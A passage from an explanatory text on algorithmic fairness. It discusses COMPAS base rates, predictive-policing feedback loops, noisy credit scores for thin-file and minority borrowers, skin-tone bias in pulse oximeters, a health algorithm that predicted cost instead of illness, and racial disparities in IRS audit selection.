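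None of the datasets concerned crime, but the same arithmetic applies to COMPAS. With the corrected base rates of 43 and 30 percent, a tool could have precision of 60 and 55 percent, true positive rates of 40 and 45 percent, and false positive rates of 20 and 16 percent, so the two groups would differ by no more than five points on each measure. However, this tool would need to be more precise than COMPAS, and it would still miss more than half of the people who are arrested again. It might also be impossible to build. Bell and colleagues already knew the true outcomes when they searched for suitable selections, so their results show that such selections exist, but not that a developer could find them by training a model on past cases.

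Two theoretical papers also go beyond the all-or-nothing result. According to *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), if a model is calibrated overall, its weighted violations of the three conditions add up to a "total unfairness budget". For a given budget, a smaller violation of one condition means a larger violation elsewhere. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that people's conduct is fixed. If people respond to the rule used to judge them, some rules can achieve both equal error rates and equal precision. By Chouldechova's formula, such a rule must make the base rates equal, unless it produces no false positives. A court would need to know how defendants respond to risk scores before it could rely on this possibility.

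### What the base rates are made of

The base rates used so far come from ProPublica's data, which record new arrests, but COMPAS is supposed to estimate the risk of a new crime. Many crimes never lead to an arrest. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015. A higher arrest rate in one group could mean that its members commit more crimes, that police make more arrests for the same conduct, or both.

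*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier research and reports ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offenses, where police go looking for violations. For violent crime, the evidence points more towards unequal offending than unequal policing. The racial proportions in victims' descriptions of their attackers roughly match those in arrest records, which would be surprising if biased arrests explained most of the racial differences in arrest rates.

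Fogliato and colleagues also examined almost 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim. After adjusting for state, they found similar arrest rates for black and white offenders in murder and rape cases. For robbery and assault, police were generally more likely to arrest white offenders. Much of this difference arose because arrest rates were lower in places with larger shares of black offenders. The researchers suggest that police may put fewer resources into less serious violence against black victims, or that residents who distrust the police cooperate less. So arrest records may overstate black offending for drugs and understate it for assault. Florida was not among the 16 states, and the data leave out unreported crimes, so the study cannot show which error was larger in Broward County.

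Even a perfect count of offenses would not explain why the groups differ. A victim can describe an attacker's apparent race, but not the schools, jobs or neighborhoods the attacker grew up around. Lam (2025), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that people who blame unjust social structures and people who blame individual choices will disagree about whether the same disparity is unfair. If unequal conditions lead to unequal offending, the unfairness arises before anyone is arrested, and even an accurate record will carry it into the score.

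The scores don't show which explanation is right. In the earlier example, 50 people in group A and 30 in group B have a new arrest. Perhaps 50 people in A and 30 in B committed new crimes, and police caught all of them. Or perhaps 50 people in each group did, and police caught all 50 in A but only 30 in B. If the rest of the files are the same, a developer would train the same tool either way, and every test based on arrests would give the same result.

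The consequences for fairness are very different, though. In the unequal-policing version, 20 people in B reoffended without getting caught. Suppose the tool flags 60 percent of them, the same share as among those who were caught. Those 12 people account for all of B's apparent false positives, so everyone flagged in B actually reoffended, compared with 60 percent of those flagged in A. The tool looked equally precise for both groups, but it is much harsher on A.

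*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a recent reanalysis of the COMPAS data, estimates the gap in recorded recidivism between otherwise similar black and white people at 12 to 19 percent, depending on the method. Because this gap is similar to earlier estimates of bias in arrests, the paper treats it as strong but not conclusive evidence of such bias. That caution seems right, since people who look similar in the data may still live in very different conditions.

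*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) followed defendants over time and found that, among people with low scores, the rearrest rate was up to 6.5 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white ones. Taken at face value, this gap means that COMPAS is not perfectly calibrated and understates the risk for black defendants with low scores, an error in their favor. But the study found no racial difference in returns to custody in any risk group. This could be because many of the extra arrests were for minor matters, which would fit heavier policing. Custody decisions can also be biased, however, so the comparison does not identify the cause.

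### How patrols shape the next prediction

Policing can also affect a person's later scores through their record. In ProPublica's analysis, each prior offense raised the odds of a medium or high COMPAS score by about 31 percent. If police patrol a neighborhood more heavily, its residents may acquire longer records and then higher scores. Researchers have studied the first step, deciding where to send patrols, in more detail.

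Kristian Lum and William Isaac, in *To predict and serve?* (2016), tested a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. The algorithm uses only past crime records and borrows from models of earthquakes, in which one shock makes another nearby more likely. Lum and Isaac estimated drug use in Oakland, California, without police data by combining a national survey with a simulated population of the city. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as other areas.

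They then ran the algorithm on Oakland's police records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents' neighborhoods for extra patrols at about twice the rate of white residents' neighborhoods, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. The patrols did not affect the data in this run, so Lum and Isaac added feedback in a second one. They assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those incidents to the records used for the next day's forecast. Predicted crime rates in the targeted areas rose further and further above those elsewhere.

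This was a simulation, and the 20 percent was an assumption. Critics also pointed out that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that people do not always use drugs at home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the researchers chose drugs because independent survey data existed, and that the feedback result did not depend on knowing where drug use took place. PredPol's founders later studied its use in Los Angeles and found that arrest rates for people of color were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the locations (The Markup, 2021). This is evidence that the software did not make matters worse than the existing practice, but not that the existing practice was fair.

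Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the feedback with a mathematical model. An urn holds red and black balls, one color for each of two neighborhoods. Every day, the police department draws a ball, sends its only officer to the matching neighborhood, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that color. The balls represent the crime record, so a neighborhood with more recorded crime gets more visits.

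If both neighborhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value, not necessarily one half. The likely range of that value depends on the balls in the urn at the start, so an initial imbalance in the records can last forever. If the crime rates are instead 10 percent for red and 11 percent for black, and the urn starts with equal numbers of balls, the next ball added is black with a probability of 11/21, or about 52 percent. Each black ball makes another visit to that neighborhood more likely, and in the long run the officer goes there every day, even though the crime rates differ by only one percentage point.

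Ensign and colleagues repeated the exercise with Oakland data, simulating how patrols would be divided between the two neighborhoods with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the neighborhood with the most incidents should have received 56.7 percent of these patrols, but its share rose to 100 percent in the simulation.

Residents' crime reports weaken the effect because they enter the record wherever the officer is. If reports and police discoveries have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the 10 percent neighborhood 46.4 percent of visits, close to its proper share of 47.6 percent. Runaway feedback should therefore be a greater danger for offenses that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession, than for burglaries. But this calculation assumes that residents of both neighborhoods report crime equally reliably. When the researchers simulated PredPol's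 own algorithm, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many resident reports.

The proposed repair discards some of the incidents that officers discover in each neighborhood, in proportion to how often officers visit it. Suppose two neighborhoods have the same crime rate, but an officer spends 90 days in one and 10 in the other. The department discards 90 percent of the discoveries from the first and 10 percent from the second, so the remaining records correspond to nine days of policing in each. In simulations, this repair moved the shares of patrols to the correct values. It works if an officer finds crime at its true rate on each visit. If officers stop more people in one neighborhood, or make arrests there for conduct they would ignore in the other, the repaired system will still send more patrols to that neighborhood.

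## Credit files and oxygen readings: input data that describe some people less well

Lenders know more about some people than others, just as police departments know more about crime in the places where officers spend their time. People get into credit records mainly by borrowing, so someone with a mortgage, a car loan and four credit cards leaves years of monthly evidence about whether they pay on time. Someone with one recent card leaves very little, and lenders call that record a thin file. Every entry in a thin file may be true, and a model may process it correctly, but the model can still treat the person badly because it has so little evidence about them.

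### How a thin file hides a good applicant

Suppose a lender rates applicants' reliability on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so that about two-thirds of people fall between 40 and 60. A credit file gives the lender an estimate of a person's reliability, but the estimate contains noise, meaning random error that is as likely to flatter a person as to harm them. The noise has a standard deviation of 5 in a thick file and 20 in a thin one. The lender's best prediction is a weighted average of the file's estimate and the average applicant:

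prediction = *w* × estimate + (1 − *w*) × 50, where *w* = 10²/(10² + noise²)

The weight *w* is 0.8 for a thick file and 0.2 for a thin one. Ana and Bea both have a true reliability of 70, but Ana has a thick file and Bea a thin one. On average, the lender will predict 66 for someone like Ana and 54 for someone like Bea. If the lender approves everyone with a prediction of at least 60, Ana has a 93 percent chance of getting a loan and Bea has a 7 percent chance.

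The lender has made no statistical mistake. Thin-file applicants with a prediction of 54 have an average reliability of 54, and Bea is one of the more reliable of them. Thin files also help weak applicants. Someone with a true reliability of 35 gets an average prediction of 38 with a thick file and 47 with a thin one, so a lender with a cutoff of 45 would usually reject them with a thick file and often accept them with a thin one. Noise harms good applicants most when the cutoff is above the average.

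### Credit scores in the US mortgage market

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured how much noisier credit scores are for some groups than for others. They examined VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial score. Their data combined 50 million anonymized Americans' credit reports for 2009 to 2017, from the credit bureau TransUnion, with property deeds, marketing data and information about lenders. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and classed the quarter of applicants with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income.

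Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after they applied. This substitute is imperfect. Among people who did get a mortgage, 42 percent of those who fell that far behind on other debts also fell behind on the mortgage, compared with about 4 percent of the rest.

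They then calculated the score's AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen person who kept up their payments has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaulted. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants, so the score ranked about 14 in 100 such pairs wrongly in the first group and 20 in 100 in the second. The AUC was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income ones.

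### Changing the model

The scoring formula could be at fault. A single formula for everybody may suit the majority best, or the training data may have contained too few minority borrowers. In either case, a developer could fix the problem without changing anyone's credit file. Blattner and Nelson tried this with their own models, which they trained on 364,979 mortgage applicants. The most accurate model used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, with 219 variables from the credit reports.

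| AUC | Non-minority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore, same applicants | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
| XGBoost, one model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| XGBoost, a separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| XGBoost, groups weighted equally in training | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

The new model was more accurate for both groups, and slightly more accurate for minority applicants than VantageScore was for everyone else. But most of the gap between the groups remained, and using separate models or equal weights barely changed it. Giving minority borrowers extra weight is the same kind of repair as adding women's pictures to the smile detector's training data, but it can't supply the information missing from a file like Bea's, which has only one credit card.

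Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine kinds of credit file, according to thickness, past defaults and whether the file included a mortgage. By their rough calculation, differences in the mix of files explained 46 percent of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53 percent for low-income applicants. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less informative for people who had seriously defaulted before, and minority applicants were overrepresented in that group too.

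The other half is harder to explain. It showed up mostly among people with no recorded default, even when their files were of the same kind. These borrowers may have used payday lenders, which often don't report to the main credit bureaus, but adding payday-loan records did not narrow the gap. Another possibility is that minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes, so their first default is harder to predict from any file. In that case, better records would not remove this part of the gap.

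### What more precise scores would change

To measure how much the noise affects actual loans, Blattner and Nelson estimated a model of lenders' decisions that works much like the example of Ana and Bea. In the model, the standard deviation of the noise in credit scores is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. They then simulated a market in which each disadvantaged group's scores were as precise as its comparison group's, while its underlying risk stayed the same.

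| | Minority: actual noise | Minority: equal precision | Low-income: actual noise | Low-income: equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 37.4% | 45.4% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Approval gap, in points | 17.1 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 17.0 |
| Wrongful rejection rate | 9.7% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| Wrongful approval rate | 14.1% | 5.1% | 9.9% | 5.5% |

Making credit scores equally precise removes almost half of the approval gap for minority applicants, but only 0.8 of a point for low-income applicants. The paper's abstract mentions a reduction of about half for "disadvantaged groups", which overstates the effect on low-income approvals. In the model, low-income applicants' scores were only about 1.2 times as noisy as other people's, so there was less noise to remove. More precise scores also exposed bad risks whom lenders had been approving by mistake. The low-income estimates are less certain,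 because the natural experiment behind them had a weaker effect on lending to that group.

Lenders also use other information, such as the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, which partly makes up for credit files that describe applicants poorly. When the simulated lenders had only the credit score, the wrongful rejection rate for low-income applicants doubled to 12.6 percent.

A rejection also keeps the applicant's credit file thin, because someone without a mortgage can't build a record of repaying one. Blattner and Nelson warn that unequal access to credit can perpetuate itself this way, much as uneven patrols do in the simulations of policing.

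### Pulse oximeters and systematic error

Taking more measurements reduces random error, because the errors tend to cancel out, but it doesn't reduce systematic error, which goes in the same direction every time. Pulse oximeters are a well-studied source of systematic error. These small clips shine red and infrared light through a finger to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Racial bias in pulse oximetry measurement*, clinicians use the readings to triage patients and to start or adjust oxygen treatment.

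Skin pigment absorbs some of a pulse oximeter's light. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* reports a 2025 experiment on live pigs in which pigment made the red-light signal less responsive to changes in oxygen, so the oximeter's output changed less than it should have. This fits what doctors see in patients with dark skin. The device overstates their oxygen level, and the error grows as the true level falls.

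The first reports of the problem are nearly 40 years old, but it became widely known in December 2020, when Michael Sjoding and colleagues published a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared oximeter readings with arterial blood gas tests, in which a laboratory machine analyzes blood from an artery. The study covered 10,789 pairs of measurements from 1,609 patients at the University of Michigan and 37,308 pairs from 8,392 patients at other hospitals (Physician's Weekly, 2021). The researchers looked for cases in which the oximeter showed a fairly reassuring 92 to 96 percent while the true saturation was below 88 percent. In the Michigan group, this happened in 12 percent of Black patients' measurements and 4 percent of white patients' (Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 2020). The figures at the other hospitals were 17 and 6 percent.

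Race is only a rough guide to skin tone, so Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin color with a handheld instrument in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. They tested five fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service had sent to covid patients at home, using 11,018 paired measurements from 903 intensive care patients. At the same true saturation, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on average for patients with dark skin than for patients with light skin, depending on the device.

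This small difference matters because the scheme told patients to seek medical help if their reading was 94 or lower. Among patients with a true saturation of 92 or less, the devices read above 94, and so gave no warning, in 1.2 to 26.9 percent of cases for light skin and 7.6 to 62.2 percent for dark skin. False alarms were less common for dark skin, as expected if the readings are too high.

These figures may not apply to people at home, because very ill patients often have poor blood flow to their fingers, which can make the skin-tone error worse. The effect on health is also less certain than the error itself. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concludes that Black patients probably have more undetected low oxygen, but finds too little evidence to say firmly how much this affects their outcomes compared with white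 patients'.

Oximeters can be noisier for some patients, too. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans' hospitals, found a larger average error and a wider spread of errors in Black patients. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* includes one large dataset in which the average error was −0.2 points for white patients and +0.6 for Black patients, with standard deviations of 6.3 and 9.1 points. Subtracting the average error would not reduce that extra spread.

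### The accuracy figure that regulators rely on

The international standard for oximeters judges accuracy by a single number, the root-mean-square error:

A_RMS = √(average error² + standard deviation²)

A_RMS squares errors, so it doesn't show whether a device reads too high or too low. Suppose a device reads 0.75 points too low on average for patients with light skin and 0.75 points too high for patients with dark skin, with a standard deviation of 2 points in both groups. Its A_RMS is 2.1 for each. But among patients whose true saturation is 92, the device will read above 94 for about 8 percent of those with light skin and 27 percent of those with dark skin. In real data, Martin and colleagues also found no clear pattern in A_RMS by skin tone, although the rates of missed low oxygen differed greatly.

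The standard, which is under revision, requires tests on only ten people and doesn't mention skin tone. The United Kingdom expects manufacturers to meet it but doesn't require them to. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended in 2013 that manufacturers include people with a range of skin tones in their tests. According to Sleep Review, a later analysis found that only 25 percent of the agency's clearance summaries since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin color.

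The FDA's draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025) proposes stricter recommendations. Manufacturers would test at least 150 people across three skin-tone groups, Healthcare Dive reported. The draft also limits how much the average error may vary with skin tone, which A_RMS alone does not. Martin and colleagues think this limit is too loose. For the saturations they studied, it would allow a difference of 1.5 points, which was the worst result among their five devices, though the limit applies across a slightly wider range of skin tones than they compared.

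The recommendations are still a draft, and they will not be binding even when final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finishing them was only a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027. Meanwhile, manufacturers can keep advertising the old figure. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, gives the new sensor's accuracy as 1.6 percent A_RMS across diverse skin tones. That is a good result, but a buyer cannot tell from it how often the sensor misses low oxygen in patients with dark skin.

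Better hardware may solve more of the problem than better rules for interpreting the readings. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) traces the error to light sources that emit a mixture of wavelengths and proposes sources that emit only one. A pilot study, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, tested a prototype of this kind and found almost no difference by skin tone. The FDA has not approved the device for clinical use.

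### Which tests miss a poor record

Checks on individual fairness, including the monitor that Biewer and colleagues built, miss both problems, as they miss Ruth's market stall, because they compare recorded data rather than the people themselves. Two patients with an oximeter reading of 95 get the same advice and so pass the check, even if one has a true saturation of 95 and the other 91. Buyl and De Bie (2022) point out in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* that comparing the people would require an unbiased test of who is similar, and that anyone who had such a test could use it to make the decisions. Similarly, a hospital that took arterial blood from every patient would have little need for oximeters.

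Economists also check for prejudice by comparing the default rates of borrowers who barely qualified for a loan. If lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, minority borrowers in this group should default less often than the others. Blattner and Nelson estimated default rates of 6.9 percent for minority borrowers and 6.3 percent for others, which gives no sign of prejudice. These estimates are imprecise, but even exactly equal rates would not have shown how noisy the credit scores were.

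Demographic parity does detect the gap in mortgage approvals, but it would give the same result if every file were perfect and the groups differed only in risk. It can also miss unfairness. If low oxygen is more common among patients with dark skin, referrals based on an oximeter that misses many of those cases could still include equal shares of both groups.

Whether a score is calibrated depends on how the lender handles noise. The lender in the example gives thin files less weight, and its scores are calibrated. VantageScore is not fully calibrated, because default rates change less steeply with the score among minority and low-income applicants. Blattner and Nelson showed in simulations that noise alone can produce this pattern if the groups' underlying risks differ, although people often take it as evidence that a score is biased against a group or in its favor.

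Comparing error rates across groups, as equalized odds does, exposes both problems if the true outcomes come from a source other than the faulty record. Repayment data showed that lenders wrongly rejected minority applicants more often, and blood tests showed that oximeters missed more cases of low oxygen in patients with dark skin. A hospital that defined low oxygen by the oximeter's reading would find no missed cases, because the labels would contain the same error.

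Such a second measurement is often expensive or available only for some people. Doctors take arterial blood mostly from the very ill, and only borrowers have repayment records. Sometimes, though, a usable measurement already exists. Many sleep clinics count a breathing disturbance towards a diagnosis of sleep apnea only if the oximeter shows a large enough drop in oxygen. An oximeter that overstates low oxygen levels the most will make these drops look too small, whereas a constant error would not affect them. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues reanalysed two existing studies that had also recorded airflow and heart rate. Among disturbances visible in the airflow, the share that met a standard requirement of a 4 percent drop was 20 to 21 percent lower in Black participants than in white ones. A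 severity measure based on heart rate showed no comparable difference. It was also associated with later heart disease or death among Black participants in both studies, whereas the oxygen-based measures were not significantly associated with either.

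## A health program that predicted cost instead of illness

Even with accurate records, a system can treat people unfairly if its developers train it to predict the wrong thing. Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. These programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms. They had data that outside researchers rarely get, including the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the outcome its developer had chosen to predict. That outcome was the cost of a patient's care, and choosing it led the hospital they studied to overlook many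 sick Black patients.

### The same score for sicker patients

The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from one year to produce a risk score for the next. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its program and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

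Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the patients' health in the year that the algorithm was predicting. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Diagnosis counts might partly reflect doctors' recording habits, but laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

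The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A hospital could not reproduce this selection exactly, because the simulation used illnesses that became known only after the algorithm produced its scores.

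### How poor access to care became a low score

The algorithm was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. This was reasonable in several ways, since insurers already have the figures, sicker people usually cost more, and one aim of the program was to save money. But spending measures the care people receive, which may be less than they need. Black patients in the study cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists, and higher for emergency visits and dialysis.

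Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poorer patients may struggle to get to appointments or take time off work, even if they have insurance. Some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. In one randomized trial, Black patients accepted more preventive care when the researchers assigned them a Black doctor. The hospital data do not show how much each reason contributed.

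Suppose Carol and Dee have the same four illnesses. Carol sees a specialist for each one, and her care costs $10,000 a year. Dee can't easily leave work for appointments, so her care costs $8,200. A model that predicts both bills perfectly will rank Dee below Carol, perhaps level with someone who has only three illnesses but sees doctors more often than she does. The hospital's mistake is to treat her lower cost as a sign of better health.

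The developer had left race out of the inputs, but this did not help Dee. Her claims still showed low bills and few specialist visits, and the label was her next bill, which would probably be low too. Leaving race out also did nothing to reveal the problem. The researchers could find the gap only because the hospital had separately recorded patients' self-reported race.

### Fair by cost and unfair by health

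Whether the algorithm was calibrated depends on the outcome used to check it.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the predicted year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the predicted year, top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the algorithm was well calibrated for cost. A developer who validated it against cost, its own label, would have found nothing wrong. The Society of Actuaries, an outside evaluator, also judged by accuracy in predicting cost when it compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one.

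Demographic parity would have been misleading in a different way. Black patients made up about 12 percent of the sample but 17.7 percent of the automatically selected group, so the algorithm selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients. This higher rate did not fully reflect how much sicker Black patients were on average, but someone who looked only at selection rates might have concluded that the algorithm favored them.

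Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data to isolate the effect of the label. All three used the same method and left out race, but each predicted a different outcome. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
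| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The new group accounted for less of the hospital's total spending, but its share of avoidable costs hardly changed, at 18.2 percent compared with 18.7 percent. Care-management programs work mainly by preventing emergencies, so a hospital that selected patients by illness would have lost very little of the program's potential savings.

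Doctors' decisions did not make up for predicting cost instead of illness. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 percent. The difference could be due to chance.

### Changing the label

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the sample, the inputs and the training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 percent.

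This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity, because only the label changed. The article does not show how many more Black patients got help, because it reports a test on past data and a plan to include the improvements in a future version. About 16 percent of the excess remained, perhaps partly because the new index still included cost.

Diagnoses are an imperfect label too, because doctors can miss illness in people they rarely see. A better label gives Dee a fairer chance of a place in one program, but it does not make it easier for her to see a specialist or end the unequal access to care that lowered her bills.

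Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, call this problem target-construct mismatch, a gap between what developers can measure and what they care about. They imagine a state that wants to give driving licenses only to safe teenagers. Because accidents are rare, its developers train a model on speeding violations instead, and safety improves much less than the state expected. Wang and colleagues also argue that even a good prediction may not identify the best decision. In the hospital's case, the sickest patients are not necessarily those whom extra nursing would help most. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the program assumes they are, and changing the label does not remove that assumption.

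### Tax audits and the choice of what to look for

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, also has to decide what its models should predict. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 audits that followed. *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the final version in 2025.

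The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighborhood. Suppose that 12 percent of taxpayers are Black, and that Black taxpayers are three times as likely as others to have a particular man's first name, twice as likely to have his surname and four times as likely to live in his neighborhood. His odds of being Black are 12/88 × 3 × 2 × 4, or about 3.3 to 1, which is a probability of 77 percent. The calculation assumes that names and neighborhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably false, but the researchers got similar results when they used neighborhood alone.

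They then estimated the audit gap in two ways. The first averages audit rates for each group, counting this man as 77 percent of a Black taxpayer and 23 percent of a non-Black one. This tends to understate the gap, because mixing the groups makes their averages more alike. The second measures how steeply audit rates rise with the probability of being Black. It tends to overstate the gap, because names and neighborhoods also carry information about other things, such as poverty. The researchers checked both tendencies on about 2.5 million North Carolina taxpayers whose voter records showed their race, and concluded that the true gap lay between the two estimates. Those estimates put the audit rate for Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate for other taxpayers.

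Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low- and middle-income workers that is larger for those with children. According to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*, Black taxpayers made 21 percent of the claims for this credit but received 43 percent of the audits related to it. The selection was largely automated and did not use race. Among claimants with similar amounts of unreported tax, Black taxpayers still faced more audits, so unreported tax alone did not explain the gap.

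The main selection program looked for people who had claimed credits they were not entitled to. To test other targets, Elzayn and colleagues used returns that the IRS had audited at random, for which they knew the errors. They ranked these returns in four ways and each time selected the top 1.45 percent, roughly the real audit rate for claimants. The table uses the first method of estimating race.

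| How the returns are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total unreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total unreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

When the target changed from overclaimed credits to all unreported tax, the gap reversed, because the two targets pick out different mistakes. By the same method, the researchers estimated that 27 percent of Black claimants and 16 percent of other claimants had wrongly claimed a dependent. They did not study the cause, but they note that Black Americans are less likely to be married, and that the rules can stop someone from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child. Wrongly claiming a dependent can cost the government at most the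 value of the credits, while there is no limit to how much business income someone can hide. The claimants who hid the most were disproportionately non-Black.

Unlike the hospital, the IRS was apparently predicting what it wanted to find, so the dispute is about its priorities. The model that predicted all unreported tax found an average of $10,164 per return, compared with $5,952 for the model that predicted overclaimed credits. But auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, and switching to the first model would raise total audit costs nearly tenfold if the number of audits stayed the same. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra tax detected would still far exceed the extra cost. Credit errors are also a problem. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the improper payment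 rate on refundable credits rose from 21.9 percent in 2024 to 26.5 percent in 2025, or about $28.1 billion.

The target explains only part of the gap. The difference in audit rates was 1.96 percentage points, and it would have been 1.08 if the IRS had known exactly who overclaimed credits. Elzayn and colleagues found signs that prediction errors differed by race. One possible reason is that birth records were more often missing the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers, which makes it harder to confirm that a child qualifies. This fault in the input data could remain even if the target changed.

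### What the IRS changed

In May, The Washington Times (2023) reported that the IRS was considering fewer audits of credit claimants and more focus on "broader tax issues". In a letter to the Senate Finance Committee that September, the IRS (2023) confirmed that its own work supported the study's general findings. It promised substantially fewer mail audits focused on credits and had already changed how its risk scores used information about where children live.

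The number of new audits of credit claimants then fell from 183,607 in fiscal 2023 to 86,521 in fiscal 2024, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA). Fewer audits affect fewer people but don't necessarily make the selection more even. If the IRS had cut the 2014 audit rates by the same 53 percent for everyone, the gap among claimants would have shrunk from 1.96 to 0.92 percentage points, but Black claimants would still have been audited at 2.9 times the rate of other claimants.

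The IRS also designed two pilots to change how it selects returns for audit. The first uses machine learning to predict who is ineligible for credits, so it tries to predict the old target more accurately. The second, which began in August 2024, looks for false business expenses on returns that claim credits, which tests part of what Elzayn and colleagues proposed. TIGTA reported in May 2025 that the IRS had no results yet and had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. It had also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing details about parents, but details were still missing for many fathers, especially Black and Hispanic fathers. In September 2026, *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported that audits still focused overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest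 taxpayers.

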